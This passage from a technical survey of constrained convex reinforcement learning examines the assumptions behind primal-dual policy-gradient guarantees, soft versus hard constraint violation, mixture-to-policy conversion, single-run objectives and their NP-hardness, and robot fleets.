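This bounds the Lagrangian, which combines the objective gap and the violation. Separating them adds a term of order C₀²/(η₂T), which is large if μ moves too slowly. PDPG uses η₂ = T^(−2/3) and the proof uses ε = T^(−1/3), so every term is of order T^(−1/3) or smaller.

If f is strongly concave, its curvature gives the mixture an extra gain that cancels the term 2βℓ²ε² for a small enough fixed ε. Then ε no longer has to shrink, and η₂ = T^(−1/2) gives a rate of T^(−1/2). The negative squared distance to an expert's occupancy measure is strongly concave, but an ordinary expected reward is not.

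### When can a neural network meet the assumptions?

The argument requires a way back from occupancy measures to parameters. Ying and colleagues assume:

1. **Full expressiveness.** The network can come arbitrarily close to any point of K, as they already assume for strong duality.
2. **Local invertibility.** Around every θ there is a neighbourhood where different parameters produce different occupancy measures. It contains the parameters for every mixture with ε up to some fixed ε̄.
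3. **A Lipschitz inverse.** A single constant ℓ bounds how far the parameters must move per unit change in d, for all θ.

Standard networks do not satisfy local invertibility as literally stated. Adding the same number to every action's score leaves a softmax policy unchanged. Ying and colleagues recognise that this rules out a global inverse and introduce the local version to deal with it. But the number can be arbitrarily small, so every neighbourhood still contains different parameters with the same policy. In networks with ReLU units, doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights also leaves the policy unchanged.

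This problem is easy to fix because the proof does not rely on uniqueness. It requires only one nearby parameter vector that produces the mixture, and extra parameters can make such a vector easier to find.

The Lipschitz condition is harder to meet. In the robot's example, the inverse θ = ln[x/(1 − x)] has slope 1/[x(1 − x)]. This slope is 6.25 at x = 0.8 and 101 at x = 0.99, and grows without bound as the policy approaches a deterministic one.

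A later version of the paper also assumes that the network's scores change at a bounded rate with θ. For a softmax policy, this contradicts the paper's other assumptions. From any θ, repeatedly mixing in the optimal occupancy measure leads to the optimal policy, and the Lipschitz condition limits the total distance that the parameters move along the way. Every policy's scores would therefore differ from the optimal policy's by a bounded amount, apart from a constant added to all scores in a state, so no policy could come close to being deterministic. This contradicts full expressiveness.

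The theorem can still hold if the designer restricts the policies. Limiting the robot's θ to values between −3 and 3 restricts x to between about 0.05 and 0.95. These shares form a convex set that contains the optimum, and ℓ is about 22. For a general network, the designer would have to check that the reachable occupancy measures still form a convex or nearly convex set.

If the parameters are the action probabilities themselves, Ying and colleagues prove that the inverse is Lipschitz with constant

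√(2(1 + |A|)) / d₀,

where d₀ is the smallest share of time that any policy spends in any state. On the 200 × 200 grid with five actions, a uniformly random start and γ = 0.99, the guaranteed value of d₀ gives a constant of about 14 million, and the convergence bound contains its square. If the agent always starts in the same place, d₀ can be zero. *On The Global Optimality Of Policy Gradient Methods* proves global optimality for unconstrained concave objectives in the tabular setting by gradient domination, a property that bounds the gap to the optimum by the size of the gradient.

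### Guarantees on average

All of PDPG's rates are for averages over rounds. The objective gap is the average of f(d*) − f(dₜ), and the violation is the positive part of the average of g(dₜ), so slack in some rounds can offset violations in others. The mixture of all T policies satisfies the same bounds. To deploy it, the designer has to store every round's network, or draw a round at random in advance and save only that round's network. The drawn network meets the bounds only in expectation, and its violation can be much larger.

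A variant called PDPG-0 tightens the constraint to g(d) ≤ −δ, like UC-CURL, but keeps δ fixed throughout a run whose length is known in advance. With δ of order T^(−1/3), the average violation is exactly zero, and the objective gap shrinks at the same rate as in PDPG. For a strongly concave objective, δ can be of order T^(−1/2). Individual rounds can still violate the original constraint.

The theorem applies only if the run is long enough to make δ smaller than the slack ξ. With the constants in the later version of the proof, this takes about 10 million rounds for the two-room robot, even ignoring the term containing β and ℓ.

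### Learning from sampled runs

The original theorems assume exact gradients. The later version, retitled *Policy-based Primal-Dual Methods for Concave CMDP with Variance Reduction* (Ying, Guo and colleagues, 2022), analyses VR-PDPG, an algorithm that has to estimate the gradients and collects one run per round.

A single run gives a noisy estimate of d, so VR-PDPG combines it with the previous estimate:

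new estimate = visits in this run + (1 − α)(old estimate − reweighted visits in this run).

The reweighting makes the run representative of the previous policy. If the two policies are similar, the original and reweighted visits have similar noise, and much of it cancels. The algorithm estimates the gradients of f and g in the same way. It makes every parameter step the same length, which keeps the two policies similar enough for the reweighting to work. It also takes the pseudo-reward from earlier rounds, so the reward doesn't depend on the run it is used to score.

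The expected objective gap and constraint violation shrink as T^(−1/4). Each run needs about ½ log T / log(1/γ) steps, so reaching accuracy ε takes of order ε⁻⁴ samples in total, up to logarithmic factors. The table ignores constants.

| Setting | Average gap and violation | Rounds to reach 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact gradients, concave f | T^(−1/3) | 1 million |
| Exact gradients, strongly concave f | T^(−1/2) | 10,000 |
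| One run per round, concave f | T^(−1/4) | 100 million |

With γ = 0.99, each run in the last row has about 900 steps. Strong concavity doesn't improve the sampled rate, because the fixed-length steps have to be small and the curvature can't offset the estimation errors.

Zhang, Ni and colleagues (2021), in *On the Convergence and Sample Efficiency of Variance-Reduced Policy Gradient Method*, need on the order of ε⁻² samples for a general utility without constraints. They, too, assume an overparameterized policy and use hidden convexity. Mondal and Aggarwal, in *Sample-Efficient Constrained Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization*, also achieve ε⁻² for ordinary cost limits. The slower rate of VR-PDPG may therefore come from the method or its proof. Ying and colleagues leave a lower bound and a guarantee for the final policy to future work.

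### The navigation experiment

Ying and colleagues tested PDPG in a two-dimensional world where an agent travels from a start to a target. It can move in four directions or stay put. The reward encourages it to approach the target and penalizes it for entering an unsafe region in the middle. Two routes around this region earn a high reward. A demonstrated route d₀ passes closer to one of them, and the constraint is

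‖d − d₀‖ ≤ 0.2

in Euclidean distance. The researchers divided the world into a 200 × 200 grid and used a policy network with two layers of 64 ReLU units.

The learned policy took the high-reward route closer to the demonstration, which shows that the method can train a small network on a problem with 200,000 state-action pairs. This is weaker evidence that the constraint works, because the agent might have taken the same route without it. With γ = 0.99, two routes of equal length that share nothing before the target are at most about 0.1 apart, so a limit of 0.2 could allow either, but with γ = 0.9 they can be about 0.3 apart. A comparison with an unconstrained agent would show whether the limit changed the choice.

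The experiment also doesn't meet the theory's assumptions. If the network takes coordinates as input, its 4,700 parameters can't represent every policy on the grid, because a policy has 160,000 free action probabilities. The theory requires a smooth function, but the Euclidean distance has a kink at d₀. Squaring the distance and its limit would fix this. The unsafe region affects only the reward, so the experiment doesn't test a constraint on entering it.

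The later version tests VR-PDPG on 8 × 8 and 20 × 20 grids, with two demonstrated routes for each. It learned faster and collected more reward than the same algorithm without the correction from earlier rounds. Averaging 100 runs per round improved on the uncorrected algorithm only marginally. These results are averages over different settings, including different distance limits. On the larger grid, the researchers kept only the best 12 of 60 combinations of settings. They compared VR-PDPG only with variants of itself.

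## What a satisfied constraint says about single policies and single runs

Most guarantees for convex constraints apply to an average over the rounds of training, over the policies in a mixture, or over the possible runs of one policy. A deployed agent follows one policy, sometimes for a single run, and can violate a constraint that the average satisfies.

### Soft and hard violation

Let gₖ be the value of g for the policy that the agent follows in round k. *Soft violation* lets slack in one round offset a violation in another, while *hard violation* doesn't:

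soft = max(0, Σ gₖ), hard = Σ max(0, gₖ).

Suppose the two-room robot's L-share may be at most 0.8, and the robot alternates between shares of 1 and 0.6. After 1,000 rounds its soft violation is 0, but its hard violation is 500 × 0.2 = 100. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* that hard violation can grow linearly while soft violation stays at zero. Soft violation can't grow while hard violation stays at zero, because it never exceeds hard violation. They describe soft violation as the standard measure for budgets and long-run averages, where a round under the limit can make up for one over it. A later safe round can't make up for a collision in the same way.

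PDPG bounds soft violation. ConRL, UC-CURL and VPDPO bound only the value of g at the average of all rounds, which is a weaker guarantee when g is nonlinear. None of the four bounds hard violation. CSPDA and the penalty method of Wolf and colleagues bound the violation of the policy they return, so a violation in one round can't be cancelled by slack in another, but their bounds hold only in expectation over training runs.

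The known bounds on hard violation are for linear cost limits. Zhou and colleagues prove that, in low-rank MDPs with unknown features, the hard violation of the policies their algorithm returns grows roughly as √K over K episodes. If they also count the random actions the agent takes to explore, the bound is of order K^(7/8). Ignoring constants, after a million episodes the first bound averages 0.001 per episode and the second 0.18. They stress that even a bound on hard violation doesn't make each episode safe.

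An agent can do better if it starts with a policy that it knows to be safe. Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, give an algorithm that, with high probability, meets every expected-cost limit in every episode. The algorithm computes an upper bound w on the expected cost of a new policy. If w exceeds the limit α, the agent follows the safe policy for the whole episode with probability

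λ = (w − α) / (w − β),

where β is an upper bound on the safe policy's cost, and otherwise follows the new one. If α is 10, β is 4 and w is 16, then λ is 0.5 and the expected cost is at most 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 16 = 10. So the episode meets its limit before the draw, but half the time the agent then follows a policy whose expected cost may be as high as 16.

### Turning a mixture into one policy

If a mixture meets a linear constraint, at least one of its policies does too, because if they all violated it, the mixture would as well. This may not hold for other convex constraints. The robot's 80:20 mixture of staying in L and moving to R meets the entropy floor, but neither policy does on its own, so testing them one by one and keeping the best wouldn't produce a policy that meets it.

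When the dynamics are known, a designer can replace the mixture with a single stationary policy. The first step is to solve the flow equations for each policy i, which gives its occupancy measure dᵢ. If the mixture draws policy i with probability wᵢ, the new policy is

π(a | s) = Σ wᵢ dᵢ(s) πᵢ(a | s) / Σ wᵢ dᵢ(s).

This is the recovery formula applied to the average occupancy measure. In each state, it gives more weight to the policies that visit that state more often.

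For example, suppose γ = 0.99 and the robot stays in L forever with probability 0.798 and otherwise moves to R at once. The mixture's discounted shares are 0.798 for staying in L, about 0.002 for leaving L and 0.2 for staying in R. The single policy therefore leaves L with probability 0.002/0.8, or about 0.0025, at each step and never leaves R. It has the same occupancy measure as the mixture, so it also meets the entropy floor.

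But conversion preserves only the expected shares. A run of the new policy stays in L for about 400 steps on average and then ends up in R for good. The entropy of a run's own discounted shares reaches 0.5 in about 28% of these runs, compared with none under the original mixture.

Conversion is hard with neural networks because it requires dᵢ(s) for every network and every state. Averaging the networks' parameters doesn't average their occupancy measures, so it can't replace conversion. Wolf and colleagues say that averaging or sampling from the iterates is generally ill-defined for policy networks. That seems too strong for sampling, since a designer can draw one of the stored networks.

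The designer can also run the mixture many times and train a new network to predict its actions. As the number of runs grows, the share of recorded visits to a state in which the mixture took action a, with each visit weighted by its discount, approaches the ratio in the formula. But the new network will make errors. By the bound of Paternain and colleagues, an error of 0.001 in each state's action probabilities can change the occupancy measure by up to 0.1 when γ = 0.99, so the designer would have to check the constraint again.

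A guarantee for the last policy makes conversion unnecessary. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* argues that averages and mixtures hide policies that oscillate and overshoot the limit. It proves that the policies themselves converge under linear cost limits, and that tightening the limit can eliminate the last policy's violation.

### When the agent runs only once

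In the 80:20 mixture, the expected L-share is 0.8, but the robot stays in one room for each whole run, so every run has an entropy of 0. If we pool the visits of two independent runs, there is a 32% chance that the runs are in different rooms, which makes the pooled entropy ln 2. The expected pooled entropy is therefore 0.32 × 0.693, or about 0.22 nats.

| Runs pooled | Expected entropy (nats) | Chance that the pool meets the floor |
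|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.222 | 32% |
| 5 | 0.380 | 67% |
| 10 | 0.443 | 62% |
| 100 | 0.495 | 54% |

The expected entropy approaches 0.5 as the pool grows, but the chance of meeting the floor doesn't approach 100%. The policy's expected L-share is exactly at the limit, so in a large pool the actual share is about as likely to exceed the limit as not. Lowering the expected share to 0.75 raises the chance of meeting the floor to about 90% for a pool of 100 runs, but reduces the reward by 0.05.

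A robot that leaves L with probability 0.1 and R with probability 0.4 has the same expected L-share, but it keeps moving between the rooms. The L-share of every run therefore converges to 0.8, which meets the floor. Over 10,000 steps, the share typically deviates from 0.8 by about 0.007, so a small margin above the floor is enough.

How quickly the share in a single run approaches its long-run value depends on how often the robot moves. With probabilities of 0.001 and 0.004, the long-run share is still 0.8, but the typical deviation after 10,000 steps is about 0.08. Gu and colleagues prove a general bound of this kind for reversible chains, in which each move between two states is as frequent as the opposite move. The bound shrinks as 1/√n over n steps. It is larger when the chain has a small *spectral gap*, meaning that the starting state affects the distribution of later states for a long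 time.

### The gap between expected and realized values

*Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning* (Mutti, De Santi and colleagues, 2022) argues that the usual formulation implicitly assumes infinitely many trials, the term research on this problem uses for runs. Its example is a robot that trains in a simulator and then acts once in the real world, where it may behave much worse than the expected value suggests, or even unsafely. A trading strategy has the same problem, because nobody can reset the market.

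Let d̂ be the share of time that K independent runs together spend on each state-action pair. Its expected value is the occupancy measure d. For a convex g, Jensen's inequality gives

E[g(d̂)] ≥ g(d),

with equality when g is linear. So the usual constraint g(d) ≤ 0 is the most optimistic version, and the expected violation over a finite number of runs can only be higher.

Santos and colleagues bound the gap from below in their paper on the number of trials. If the function has a curvature of at least c in every direction, then

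E[g(d̂)] − g(d) ≥ (c / 2K) Σ Var(d̂₁(s, a)),

where d̂₁ comes from a single run. The gap therefore shrinks no faster than 1/K, and it is large when runs differ a lot from one another. For the robot that settles in one room, the same calculation gives at least 0.16/K, while the true gap in entropy is about 0.5/K for large K.

They also bound how far one set of runs is likely to be from the expected value. Ignoring logarithms and the error from cutting runs short, the bound is of order L√(SA/K), where K is the number of runs, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and L limits how fast the function changes. With L = 1, 1,000 steps per run and 95% confidence, the two-room robot needs about 8,500 runs to bring the bound to 0.1. Mutti and colleagues had already proved a similar 1/√K bound on the loss from optimizing for infinitely many runs when the agent will have only a few.

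The 2022 paper suggested that the difference disappears if runs are infinitely long. Santos and colleagues show that this is only partly right. In the long-run version, the difference is zero for any stationary policy if every deterministic stationary policy leads to a single set of recurring states. If runs can get trapped in different sets of states, the difference can remain. With discounting, it can remain even without such traps, because the first steps carry most of the weight and later steps can't average them out. In their experiments, adding a little noise to the transitions removed the traps and the long-run difference, but not the discounted one.

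The papers state all of these bounds for objectives, but the bounds also apply to a constraint g because they concern the value of a convex function. The 2022 paper lists linearly constrained problems as unaffected by the number of trials, which is true of the expected cost. An individual run can still exceed a linear limit. For example, if the L-share may be at most 0.8, 80% of the settling robot's runs exceed that limit.

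### Why memory helps

Remembering the past doesn't help an agent with an ordinary convex objective, but it can help when the objective applies to a single run. Suppose a robot starts in the middle of three rooms in a row and has time to visit a side room, return to the middle and visit a side room again. It should see both side rooms, but each time it leaves the middle it has a 10% chance of ending up in the one it didn't choose.

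A robot with a stationary policy uses the same probabilities on both occasions, so it sees both sides in at most half of its runs. A robot with a clock can aim left first and right second, and sees both sides in 82% of runs. A robot that remembers where it has been can aim for the side it missed, which raises the figure to 90%. The stationary policy that flips a coin maximizes the entropy of the expected visits, so a method that considers only d would not rank the other two higher.

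Mutti, De Santi and colleagues prove in *Convex Reinforcement Learning in Finite Trials* (2023) that some deterministic policy with full memory is always optimal for a single run. If the state is the whole history so far and the agent receives a reward of f(d̂) at the end, the problem is an ordinary MDP, which always has a deterministic optimal policy. A policy without memory has to randomize wherever the best action depends on the past, and the randomness lowers its performance.

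The 2022 paper tested this on three tiny problems with runs of 5 to 12 steps. In every run, the policies with memory achieved a perfectly even spread in the entropy problem and matched the expert exactly in the imitation problem. The policies that were optimal for infinitely many runs fell short in some runs. The third problem, about avoiding bad outcomes in a risky investment, gave a similar result.

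### Planning for a single run is NP-hard

The number of histories grows exponentially with the length of the run. In *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration*, Mutti, De Santi and Restelli (2022) proved that finding the best policy with memory is NP-hard when the objective is entropy. The 2023 paper extends this result to convex reinforcement learning in general.

*Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning* (Santos, Sardinha and Melo, 2025) gives a simpler proof for the discounted case. The proof uses the subset sum problem, which is to decide whether some of the numbers in a given set add up to a target. The agent passes through one state per number and decides whether to include that number in the total. The objective is the squared difference between the total and the target, which is a smooth convex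 function of the agent's visits.

No subset of the numbers 3, 5 and 8 adds up to a target of 12, and the closest totals are 11 and 13. But a policy that includes each number with probability 0.75 has an expected total of 12, so the squared difference from the target is zero when computed from expected visits. A convex solver would easily find such a policy, even though every run of it would miss the target.

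The theorem is stated for an objective, but it also applies to constraints. It proves that it is hard to decide whether any policy keeps the expected value of a convex function over one run below a threshold, which is the same as deciding whether a single-run constraint is feasible. Finding a policy that satisfies such a constraint is therefore NP-hard in general, even if we ignore the policy's reward.

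Learning is less of an obstacle than planning. The 2023 paper shows that if an oracle solves the planning problem and the objective is known, regret over K episodes of T steps is at most of order T²S√(AK). This bound grows with √K, as in ordinary reinforcement learning.

To make planning practical, the 2025 paper replaces the history with a running total of discounted visits to each state-action pair, which is enough for optimal behaviour. The agent then uses Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many continuations from the current state and picks the most promising action. This way, the agent plans only for situations it reaches.

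Santos and colleagues ran tree search with 4,000 simulated continuations per step and compared it with the policy that is optimal for infinitely many runs. The tasks were exploration, imitation and protection against the worst of several cost functions, in small examples and three standard test environments. Tree search did better in eight of the nine settings and about equally well in the ninth. The method needs a simulator, and the running total becomes hard to handle when there are many state-action pairs.

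Santos, Vital and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware General-Utility Markov Decision Processes*, extend the method to agents that care about bad runs more than good ones. If z is the loss of a run, the agent minimizes

(1/β) ln E[exp(βz)],

which is close to the average loss for small β and gives more weight to bad runs as β grows. In their example, a robot explores three rooms but may break down for good on the way to the third. With a small β the robot tries to reach the third room, and with a large one it keeps moving between the two safe rooms.

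The planning methods in these papers handle objectives but not constraints. In principle, a single-run constraint fits the classical theory once the state includes a record of past visits. The expected value of g(d̂) and the probability that g(d̂) exceeds zero are then both linear in the occupancy measure over the larger state space. The difficulty is the number of states, since with ten rooms and 100 steps there are about 4 trillion possible combinations of visit counts at the end of a run.

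Santos and colleagues cite older work on limits that a single run must meet, by Ross and Varadarajan and by Haviv, from 1987 to 1996. In these papers, a run's average cost must stay below a threshold with probability one. Those limits are linear in the run's visits.

### Fleets and repeated tasks

One reply is that many agents run more than once. A delivery company may operate thousands of robots, and a warehouse robot may repeat the same task every day. In these cases, the expected occupancy measure describes what will happen across all the runs, and single runs matter less.

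The reply is sound when the requirement concerns the total over many independent runs, as with crowding at charging stations, a shared energy budget or a whole fleet's coverage of a city. If 2,000 robots each settle in L with probability 0.8, their pooled L-share typically deviates from 0.8 by only about 0.009, so a small margin is enough even though each robot stays in one room.

Satisfying a constraint on average doesn't guarantee that each run meets the requirement. If every robot in a fleet has to stay close to a trusted route, half may stray to the left and half to the right, so that the fleet's average satisfies the constraint even though no robot stays close to the route. An average is also not enough when a patrol robot has to check every room on each shift, or when a patient's treatment has to stay within safe bounds.

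For small fleets, the best policy also depends on whether the robots can communicate. The 2023 paper by Mutti and colleagues shows that a fleet with perfect communication is equivalent to one large agent with a single run, so a deterministic policy with memory is optimal. Ten robots can agree that eight go to L and two to R, which gives a pooled entropy of 0.500 every time. Without communication, the best policy may have to be random, because identical deterministic robots in a deterministic environment would all do the same thing. Ten robots that choose independently average only 0.443.

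Independence between robots is easy to lose when the policy is a mixture. If a company draws one network from the list that training produced and installs it on every robot, all 2,000 robots will settle in the same room, and the fleet's entropy will be 0. To get the average that the theorem describes, the company has to draw a network separately for each robot.
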